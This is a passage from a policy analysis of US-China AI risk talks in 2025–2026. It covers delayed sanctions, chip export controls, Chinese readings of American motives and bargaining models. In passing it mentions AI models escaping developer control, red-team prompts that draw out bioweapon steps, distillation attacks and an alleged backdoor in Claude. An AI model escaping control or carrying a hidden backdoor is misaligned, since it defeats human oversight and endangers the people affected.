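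That figure measures what China bought, which may be much less than Washington was willing to let it buy. But Schumer did not tie the looser controls to AI risk talks, and there are other explanations for them, including Nvidia's wish to sell chips.

### Measures that wait for a meeting

The critics' best evidence is of delayed action against China. When the State Department postponed Blinken's trip to Beijing over the Chinese balloon in February 2023, it also quietly held back measures against China, according to four sources and internal emails cited by Reuters in *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023). On 6 February Rick Waters, who ran the department's China office, told staff that Blinken wanted "to push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to delay them.

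One of those actions would have revoked export licences related to Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Commerce Department had written the rule, and the defence and energy departments were ready to back it in late February. The sources said Wendy Sherman, Blinken's deputy, did not support stricter rules while the State Department was trying to revive the trip. The agencies responsible never voted on the rule.

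The department also delayed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses of Uyghurs, first in October 2022 and again in mid-January 2023, the second time because Blinken's visit was too close. The balloon had not yet appeared, so it cannot explain either delay.

Beijing seems to have asked for only part of this. A Chinese official confirmed to Martina that a new visit would be more likely if Washington set aside the balloon issue, and said China did not want the FBI to publish its findings. Martina reported no Chinese demand to spare Huawei or drop the Uyghur sanctions. American officials may have guessed what would upset Beijing, much as Baldwin imagined Japan adjusting its policy before any Saudi official asked. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, told Martina that the department was in "a trap of its own making".

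A senior State Department official replied that the department had helped coordinate a record number of sanctions and export controls, and that the order of these actions mattered. The four sources were critical of the policy, so they had reason to present the delays in a bad light. But McCaul (2023), then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Blinken that the report matched what the committee had been hearing for months.

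In a second case, in July 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had frozen curbs on technology exports to protect trade talks and help Trump get a meeting with Xi. The report cited eight people, including current and former officials, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. They said the Commerce Department's export control bureau had orders to avoid tough moves on China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). Former security officials warned the administration of a "strategic misstep", according to Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China*.

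Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* relayed a similar Reuters report in February 2026, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing. The shelved measures included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

If these reports are right, American officials hold back measures that might endanger a meeting they want. But none of the meetings was about AI risk. Blinken's trip concerned the whole relationship, and in 2025 the two governments had no AI risk talks to protect. The pause of February 2026 came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. American officials may value a visit by their top diplomat or a summit between presidents far more than a dialogue on AI.

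Washington also openly suspended a measure in the trade deal that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. It agreed to roll back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies in exchange for China's pause on rare-earth controls, according to Fortune (2025). Because the two sides traded one restriction for another, the deal shows little about what Washington would give up for talks.

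The Geneva talks are a better test of the fear, because no presidential summit was near. One week before them, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods. So the Biden administration did not protect its AI talks the way its State Department had protected Blinken's trip. It may have valued the talks less than the trip, or seen more to gain from being tough on China in an election year.

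The 2026 talks are harder to judge because they took place around summits. Holding back a measure before a summit protects everything on the agenda, so the AI talks could benefit from a delay made for other reasons. Frequent meetings also leave fewer convenient dates for acting. If officials avoided new measures for six weeks before each of the four presidential meetings planned for 2026, they would hold back for roughly 21 weeks, or two-fifths of the year, even though the last two periods overlap because those meetings are only about three and a half weeks apart. Short postponements can add up, as they did with the Uyghur sanctions, which the State Department delayed at least twice before the balloon appeared.

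Yet Washington tightened its chip rules in November, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, just after a scandal at Nvidia had strengthened support in Congress for tougher controls. This suggests that domestic pressure can outweigh the wish for a quiet summit. Days before the change, MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the tougher line would not stop the AI talks.

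Moolenaar complained that month that the Commerce Department had gone a year without updating its entity list, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. The trade truce could explain this, but Moolenaar asked whether Nvidia's influence was to blame. Outsiders cannot easily tell which was the cause, because they see only that the list has not been updated.

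Singleton has since argued more broadly, in FDD's *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026), that calm itself can be a concession. Beijing wants time to build around American technology controls, and Washington needs time to reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies. If tensions fall and Washington wastes the time, Beijing will have gained the more valuable concession without making one. But Singleton also records that the calmer relationship after Busan did not stop Washington from continuing to tighten technology controls and approving an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan.

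### What would the experts reveal?

Blumenthal thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Americans would give away little by discussing which dangers are worst, but they could give away more by exchanging testing methods, one of Bessent's aims. For example, a tester who explains how to get a model to disclose the steps for making a biological weapon also shows others how to get those steps.

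Singer wants the two countries to compare testing practices without explaining the prompts they use to draw sensitive data out of models or sharing the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to work closely with AI companies, whose staff could spot a trade secret that an official might miss.

China also has other ways to get American technology. McGuire lists chip smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Both seem faster ways to steal technology than a supervised meeting of officials.

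Former officials argue that Washington could learn more from the talks than Beijing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talks show where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. She added that a government that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand the other's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

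It is hard to say which side would learn more. American companies are ahead, so their methods are more worth learning, and anyone can already study the many models that Chinese companies release openly. But the Chinese government's plans and worries are much less public. Both the fear of leaks and Chu's reply assume that people with technical knowledge attend. The diplomats who led the Chinese team at Geneva could probably have said little about Chinese laboratories, and might have struggled to use any technical secrets they heard. If Beijing sends more specialists, Washington can give away more but also learn more, so Chu's argument gives Beijing a reason not to send them.

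### Promises that bind one side

The R Street Institute supports talking but advises Washington not to sign anything. It cites two earlier agreements as warnings. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute expects cheating on an AI treaty to be even harder to detect, because nobody can measure a model's power as inspectors measured battleships, and a laboratory that obeys the treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

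Neither example clearly shows that a treaty weakened the side that kept it. The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five the United States could have. When Japan withdrew, the US Navy as a whole was still smaller than the naval treaties allowed, so Congress's reluctance to pay for ships had limited it more than the treaties had. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union cheated on that treaty, but the United States would probably have gone without the weapons anyway.

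Gallagher cites two of President Barack Obama's dealings with China as failures. Obama hoped that Xi would not militarize new islands in the South China Sea, but China put weapons on them. In 2015, Obama also announced an agreement meant to slow Chinese cyberattacks on American companies. The agreement's record is more mixed. Security researchers saw fewer of these attacks around that time, but the decline had started earlier, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise.

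McGuire also thinks that China has a poor record on arms control and that nobody could verify an agreement limiting China's AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their starting premise is that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If they are right about this, a government that cheated successfully could gain a great deal.

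Since neither government is seeking binding limits from the other, the incident channel may be the first real test of this fear. If Washington reports its accidents and Beijing doesn't, Beijing will learn about American weaknesses without revealing its own. Washington could then stop reporting, but only if it had another way to find out about Chinese accidents.

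## How do Chinese officials and experts explain Washington's wish to talk?

Several Chinese commentators suspect that Washington wants AI risk talks for its own advantage, as American critics suspect of Beijing. These commentators think Washington wants to hold China back or to help a president before an election. Other Chinese experts, many of whom meet Americans regularly, believe Washington is at least partly worried about the dangers it wants to discuss.

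Chinese officials and experts do not speak with equal authority. Ministers and their spokespeople state government policy. State media follow the Communist Party's line, though their commentators sometimes go further than the government has. Scholars speak for themselves, within limits set by the Party, and those who publish in English know that Americans will read their work.

The Chinese government has said little in public about why Washington wants to discuss AI. On 28 September 2026, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun offered to keep talking, and added that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that relations with Washington should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November his colleague Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI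 governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). A much blunter official account of American motives predates the AI talks.

### Qin Gang and the guardrails

In early 2023 Biden's officials often said they wanted to compete with China without conflict, and to put "guardrails" around the competition. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, rejected this on 7 March, a month after the balloon incident. China Daily (2023) quotes him as saying the supposed competition was an attempt to contain and suppress China. In his view, guardrails would require China not to respond to insults and attacks, which he called "just impossible".

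Qin also compared the two countries to Olympic runners, one of whom keeps trying to trip the other. A columnist at Global Times, a Party newspaper, called his remarks an excellent summary and described American rhetoric as deceptive.

Qin was talking about the whole relationship, but his objection also applies to safety talks. If talks make a clash less likely, Washington can put more pressure on China at less risk to itself, and may be encouraged to do so. A Chinese official who believes this has a reason to refuse talks even if refusing wins no concessions, because uncertainty keeps Washington careful.

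Such an official would also ask for American restraint in return, in the conduct Beijing objects to. A tariff cut would not address a complaint about American pressure. Beijing made this kind of demand in July 2024, when it tied nuclear talks to arms sales to Taiwan.

Qin's argument is weaker for many of the dangers that AI risk talks cover. A warning about a model that has escaped its developer's control, or about criminals who have obtained one, would not make it safer for Washington to impose sanctions. The argument fits military AI better, since a government that can quickly explain an accident to its rival may be more willing to deploy accident-prone systems.

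Beijing agreed to AI risk talks at Woodside eight months after Qin's remarks, and by 2026 Chinese scholars were themselves using "guardrails", the word he had disputed. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that the more each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Qin had objected to limits that he thought Washington would set for China, whereas Cai described guardrails that both countries would adopt.

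### Rules that suit the leader

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) treats this as Beijing's biggest concern about the talks. She infers that officials share the fear because they have seen Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

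Xi came close to saying so in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. He said AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, without naming any country.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants there, examines what Bessent said around the Beijing summit. He claimed that the talks were possible because America was ahead, and they interpret this as a way of showing that Washington was raising the subject out of confidence. They also cite his plan to build American methods and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", which they see as revealing an ambition to set global norms, with the US–China talks as a blueprint. Bessent's remark about this plan is better evidence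 for the Chinese suspicion than anything Yuyuan Tantian offered, because he was the American in charge of the dialogue.

A safety rule can favour one country without mentioning either. For example, a rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models (the files needed to run a copy) would require a bigger change from Chinese developers, who release open models, than from the leading American companies, which keep their best models on their own computers. Cai seems to have had such rules in mind when she warned against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

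Other rules would hurt the leader more. A limit on the size of the largest training runs would affect American companies first, because they have more chips. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, accuses Beijing of wanting AI arms control for this reason. It argues that China knows it is behind in developing models and expects American companies to obey a treaty while Chinese companies ignore it (NIPP 2026). So suspicious people in both countries believe that the other side wants rules in order to win, and both could be right if they have different rules in mind.

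A government that expects to lose from the rules will want more compensation than one that is merely uninterested. In the earlier example, talks were worth 10 to government A and 4 to government B, and A made a concession worth 3. Suppose A is Washington and B is Beijing. If Beijing thinks the resulting rules would leave it 2 worse off, the talks are worth −2 to it. With k at 1, Washington's concession under Nash's rule rises to 6, and each government ends up with 4.

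Washington could do better by changing the rules. Suppose it loses 2 by dropping the rule Beijing objects to, and the talks are again worth 4 to Beijing. Washington's concession then falls to 2, and both governments end up with 6. An American negotiator who hears that safety talks are a form of containment might therefore ask which rule the Chinese object to before discussing chips or tariffs.

Some Chinese commentary also suggests that time is on China's side. On 26 July Global Times argued that American alarm at Chinese open models "makes sense" and that Washington no longer expected to knock China out and was trying to keep its lead for as long as possible (Asia Times, 2026). The Fudan paper cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. A government that expects to catch up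 has a reason to delay binding rules until it can negotiate as an equal, though it can still attend meetings in the meantime.

### What happened to the Soviet Union

Mark Beall and other Americans travelled to China in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. Beall told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

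The reply is doubtful as history. Nuclear treaties limited American weapons too, and most accounts attribute the Soviet collapse far more to a failing economy and to the republics that wanted independence. But the reply matches McGuire's description of Chinese military strategists, who call arms control a "struggle" and think Moscow conceded too much. On this view, the stronger country proposes limits when it is ahead to preserve its lead.

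China's own experience gives the idea some support. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They had already carried out hundreds of tests, while China was a year away from its first. Beijing called the treaty a fraud that protected the three powers' nuclear monopoly. Beijing was right that the Americans had China in mind. During the negotiations President John F. Kennedy told his envoy to find out whether Moscow would act against the Chinese bomb programme or accept American action against it.

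Beijing later changed its position and in September 1996 signed a ban on all nuclear tests, two months after its own last test. By then it had tested far fewer weapons than the Americans, but enough to build the arsenal it wanted. China accepted a limit without insisting on complete equality, which suggests that its attitude to limits depends partly on whether it already has what it thinks it needs.

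Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the same suspicion while the Geneva talks on AI were being arranged and afterwards. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The article also quotes attendees who remember the Chinese delegates at Geneva dismissing runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry.

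Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, similarly says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says the closest parallel is China's current nuclear build-up, in which Beijing seems to be racing for parity so that it does not have to negotiate from a weaker position.

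Most of this testimony comes from Americans or from people who work in American institutions. They may best remember the remarks that expressed the most suspicion, and an official like Sullivan has some reason to blame Chinese attitudes for talks that achieved little. But they disagree about much else in China policy, so their agreement on this point is some evidence that they are right.

If Beijing thinks this way, it would want to close the gap before accepting limits on AI, and an unrelated concession would not change that. The quickest way to catch up is to get better chips, which Washington is least willing to give up. McGuire would see a demand for chips as an attempt to exploit American eagerness, but a Chinese strategist might not think of it as extortion, because he would not consider a treaty safe until China had caught up.

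China can more easily accept joint statements that do not require it to stay behind in any area. One example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls the two presidents' first substantive joint statement about AI's dangers to national security. A warning line would also be easier to accept, provided that the warnings do not reveal too much.

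That proviso matters to the Chinese as well. *MAD problem* reports that some of them fear Americans will use exchanges of safety data to steal technical secrets, much as Senator Blumenthal fears the Chinese will. American supporters of the talks have not made it easier to reassure them. The former officials who told Chow that a dialogue would expose China's vulnerabilities were trying to persuade sceptics in Washington, but their remarks appeared in the South China Morning Post, which people in Beijing also read.

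### A gain before the midterms

Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong province, told readers in July 2026 that Washington "only wants to walk away with maximum political gain at minimum cost". According to Asia Times, Chen called Trump's overture a tactical move before the November midterm elections and expected the September talks to produce a few toothless clauses. He predicted that the American strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. He also accused Washington of seeking global rules that would leave other countries permanently behind.

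If Beijing believed Chen, it would expect American interest to fade and would want any concession early. It would also be wary of promises. Suppose Washington offers Beijing either one concession worth 3 now, or ten monthly concessions worth 0.5 each, starting now and ending if Washington loses interest. If Beijing sees a 95% chance that this interest survives from one month to the next, the monthly concessions are worth about 4 on average. At 80%, they are worth only about 2.2, and Beijing should take the single concession. The two offers are about equal at 88%.

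This creates a problem for Oye's remedy of delivering promised benefits in stages, because a partner who thinks the other side's interest is temporary will want everything at once. When each government doubts that the other will keep talking, they may fail to agree on a schedule even if they agree on what each should deliver overall.

Chen expected Washington to refuse any compromise on export controls or access to technology, the issues he thought China truly cared about, and he did not advise Beijing to demand early concessions. A Chinese official who agreed with him would have had little reason to treat the talks as a way to get chips, contrary to McGuire's view.

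Washington tightened its chip rules in November, after the midterms, which partly supports Chen's explanation, though the Nvidia scandal may explain the change just as well. But Bessent was still promoting the dialogue in a speech a week after the vote, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Either Chen was wrong about the motive, or Trump still saw some political benefit in the talks. Trump also had another reason to want good relations with Xi, because he was hosting the G20 in December.

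Chinese state media did not treat the election as a turning point. On 12 November an editorial in China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, responded to Bessent's speech. It accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, but it supported dialogue to manage the risks. Five days later a commentary from Phoenix TV, a broadcaster based in Hong Kong, cautioned that the Democrats' victory did not mean a softer China policy. It predicted that Washington would adjust expensive or ineffective measures and keep restrictions on key technologies.

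The Phoenix commentary quoted Zhai Kun, a professor at Peking University, who compared the trade negotiations to exchanging pieces in Chinese chess to gain the initiative. He said each side was seeking a response to its own concerns and better bargaining terms. He argued that fiercer competition made it more valuable to have places where the two countries could disagree and stay in contact, and he did not treat such manoeuvring as a reason to stay away.

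The Fudan authors consider advanced chips the most easily verified test of sincerity in the AI dialogue, and they apply it to both governments. But an American official who was terrified of AI accidents might still refuse to sell chips for fear of what China would do with them. Beijing could then mistake a sincere worry for a tactical one and demand more in return for talks.

### Taking the danger seriously

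Some prominent Chinese figures were asking for AI risk talks before Washington showed much interest. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called at the World Economic Forum in Davos for the official dialogue to resume. In February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so neither was responding to it or to an American request.

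An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's intelligence ministry, appeared on the day Trump landed in Beijing. It cited Mythos and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards an effective system of governance. This argument flatters both governments and gives Beijing a reason besides safety to join talks, since China would be one of two leaders.

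Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have made the most detailed case for talks, though their interests have changed since 2023. Soon after Woodside, Tsinghua researchers expected more from talks on subjects such as crime, terrorism and AI's social effects than from talks on military ones, according to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. After Geneva, *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) called for a regular dialogue. By September 2026, Sun Chenghao was listing AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as dangers the two countries shared.

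Sun separates these dangers from the competition over chips, computing power and models. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he proposes that both governments name the departments responsible, agree on which incidents require a warning, and have officials meet technical experts regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, said that "as long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing," and wants clear conditions for using a crisis line.

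Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gives a reason for official talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026): one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it learned the truth. Experts can compare testing methods at an unofficial conference, but in such a crisis only a government can credibly tell another that it did not order an attack.

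If Chinese leaders agree with Xiao, their threat to suspend the talks is harder to believe, because Beijing would face the same risk of a mistaken retaliation as Washington and would lose its own means of explaining an accident. In the earlier calculation, this raises c, the monthly loss to the government that walks out. The suspicious readings make the threat easier to believe, because an official who thinks the talks are a trap or an election stunt believes China loses little by leaving them.

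There are signs that Chinese concern about AI safety is more than diplomatic language. Xiao notes that Xi made AI safety one of the four main parts of his Shanghai speech. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results alongside any model in the past year. Researchers may be more worried than companies, and neither group decides whether officials attend talks.

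The scholars who favour dialogue are not a representative sample either. Xiao and Sun's centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS. People who have spent years in such meetings are likely to believe in them. Xiao also wrote her essay for Foreign Policy, an American magazine, while Chen was writing for Chinese readers, who may prefer to hear that Washington is scheming. Their audiences may explain the difference between them as much as any division inside the government does.

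Xiao is skeptical of Washington's interest in talks. She writes that the United States has expressed a "strong interest" in discussing shared risks while increasingly treating China's AI development as a threat and adding sanctions and export controls. She also finds a contradiction in Beijing's position, since it asks for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out its own agenda. Her examples of growing mistrust include an alert from China's national vulnerability database about a supposed backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

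Xiao suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, to improve the atmosphere. She presents this as a way to give technical talks a chance, and she does not threaten that China will stay away otherwise. American critics would recognize it as the kind of delay they complain about. A short pause by both governments might be a fair exchange, but Washington would probably give up more because it has more restrictions waiting to be imposed.

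## Did the talks and the chip restrictions become bargaining chips for each other in 2026?

In November 2026 Washington did the opposite of what Xiao had suggested by issuing a major chip restriction three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If American eagerness for AI risk talks had given Beijing leverage, we would expect Washington to have eased its chip controls once the talks were under way, or Beijing to have suspended the talks when the controls tightened. The order of events in 2026 is a rough test of both predictions.

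- January: The Trump administration approved limited exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Domino Theory, a news site.
- Mid-May: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start AI risk talks.
- 4 June: China's commerce ministry protested at an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported.
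- 5 August: China retaliated against American restrictions on other products, including drones and routers.
- Late September: Officials discussed AI in New York, and days later the presidents agreed on the incident channel.
- 16 October: China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.
- 20 October: The ministry protested at American curbs on Chinese AI companies and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue.
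- 16 November: The US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.
- 17 November: Beijing threatened countermeasures.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.
- 24 November: China extended its suspension of a ban on selling certain minerals to the United States.

### Did chip concessions follow the talks?

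The H200 approval is the only clear loosening of chip restrictions on the list, and it came in January, four months before the agreement to talk. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos, and Washington had shown little interest in AI risk talks, so the approval was probably not a concession to get them. It may have improved the mood before Trump's trip to Beijing, or just given Nvidia the sales it wanted.

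Washington tightened its chip restrictions in June and again in November. Domino Theory reported that it had not agreed to loosen controls on more advanced chips such as Nvidia's B30A. In November, Bessent still named the H200 as the best chip China could buy under licence, and he credited Trump's "very firm line", according to AsiaOne.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in the spring that Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. Anthropic argued for tighter controls, saying that companies in both countries would rush out less thoroughly tested models if China caught up. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the controls even if that argument were wrong.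 Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that Anthropic had not explained how a safety dialogue could survive "sharper competitive denial".

By December, Washington had come closest to following McGuire's advice to talk and tighten chip restrictions at the same time. Contact between the two governments survived, though Triolo had doubted it would. But he was particularly worried about technical discussions, and neither government has shown that many took place.

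Officials could also have made a concession by delaying a rule, which the list wouldn't show. When the November rule appeared, Moolenaar said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But no public evidence suggests that officials had the rule ready by summer and held it back to protect the September summit, and the Nvidia scandal and pressure from Congress are enough to explain why it came in November.

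Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, added that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His opposition would have made it hard for Bessent to offer China better chips.

### A bigger blow than the H200

The November rule dealt with chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. For example, a Chinese developer could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia that had legally bought Nvidia's best chips. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

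It also limits who may use the chips once they are installed. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported a threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, for certain kinds of access. About 750 H200s provide that much. The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in any country on a US arms-embargo list, which includes China.

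Losing this access could hurt Chinese developers badly. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate. Still, if Beijing was ever going to use the AI talks to defend its access to chips, the threat of losing overseas computing was a good occasion to do so.

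Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The commerce ministry asked Washington to return to consultation and said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed, but neither mentioned the AI talks.

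The Chinese commerce ministry's threat was vague about what more the US would have to do to "insist", since Washington had already issued the rule, which took effect on the day the presidents met. The US Commerce Department had published it as an interim final rule, which usually lets an agency collect comments and make changes after the rule is in force. Beijing may have hoped to get the rule softened before deciding how to respond.

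### How Beijing retaliates when it wants to

Beijing was willing to retaliate during the trade truce. In August, it banned six American entities from dealing with Chinese organizations, tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, and opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). It also suspended some factory inspections by American certification agencies.

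Most of Beijing's measures responded to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, on products and services including drones, routers, submarine cables and testing laboratories. Beijing chose targets in some of the same industries. It did not disrupt the planned AI talks, and officials met to discuss AI less than seven weeks later. China's commerce ministry called the measures "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations.

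According to the ministry, the American regulator had been adding restrictions since Trump and Xi met in Busan nine months earlier. Beijing had not responded to many of them before it acted. The lack of countermeasures in the first weeks after the November rule is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

The commerce ministry did have an easy way to retaliate that month. In 2024 China had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

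Instead, a week after its threat, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry, who called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". But the extension was for only two months, compared with a year for the first suspension, and a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

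On 30 November, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative's office jointly warned American businesses about new Chinese laws. China's commerce ministry accused the three agencies of "malicious interference" in China's internal affairs, according to People's Daily's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). As of 5 December, Beijing appeared to have taken no countermeasure against the chip rule itself.

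American critics treat a postponed sanction as a concession made for good relations, and the same standard should apply to Beijing. If Beijing shelved a countermeasure in November to protect a summit, it made the same kind of concession as Washington did when it held back measures to save Blinken's trip.

### The October statement

The only Chinese statement on the list to mention both American restrictions and the AI dialogue came on 20 October. The United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies and had sanctioned some Chinese firms over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry told Washington to revoke the measures and, in the same sentence, said it hoped the United States would carry out what the two presidents had agreed and "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions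 on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

The ministry was repeating words that had been in use for weeks, though a suspicious American might take them as a hint that the dialogue depended on lifting the chip restrictions. After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

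In the statement, Beijing also asked for more use of the dialogue. If it had wanted to use the talks as leverage against the curbs, it would more plausibly have said that the curbs were making the talks difficult, as Lin Jian said in July 2024 that arms sales were making nuclear consultations difficult. Beijing may have hoped to discuss the curbs within the dialogue, as its delegates raised chips at Geneva. That would be a dispute about the agenda, and it would give Beijing a reason to attend.

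Four days earlier, the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on some AI models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, which was also Bessent's main worry. But the draft exempts technology already released as open source, including the models Bessent was worried about. The controls might later give Beijing new leverage, because it could grant or refuse licences as Washington does with chips, but they were not a safety concession to the United States.

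### How much can three protests prove?

Beijing protested in June, October and November without suspending the talks. Suppose an observer started the year thinking it equally likely that Beijing was willing to hold them hostage and that it was not. Suppose also that a willing government would suspend the talks after any one American measure with probability 0.3, while an unwilling one might do so for other reasons with probability 0.05. After three measures and no suspension, the observer should put the chance that Beijing is willing at

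0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.95³),

or about 29%.

That is a substantial fall from 50%, but the estimate gives too much weight to the earlier protests, because in June the two governments had only promised to talk and the October measures did not concern chips. If only November counts, the chance falls to 42%.

Even in November, it is unclear whether the talks became a bargaining chip. Beijing could have let that month's planned dialogue round slip to punish Washington for the chip rule, but the two sides had announced no separate date for the round before the rule came out. A silent postponement would also be a poor way to win a concession, since Washington might mistake it for a scheduling problem.

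Beijing had little to suspend in any case, because no meeting had been scheduled and the two governments were still setting up an incident channel. Threatening to suspend the talks may bring more leverage once they are worth more.

### Did China confirm the understanding on military decisions?

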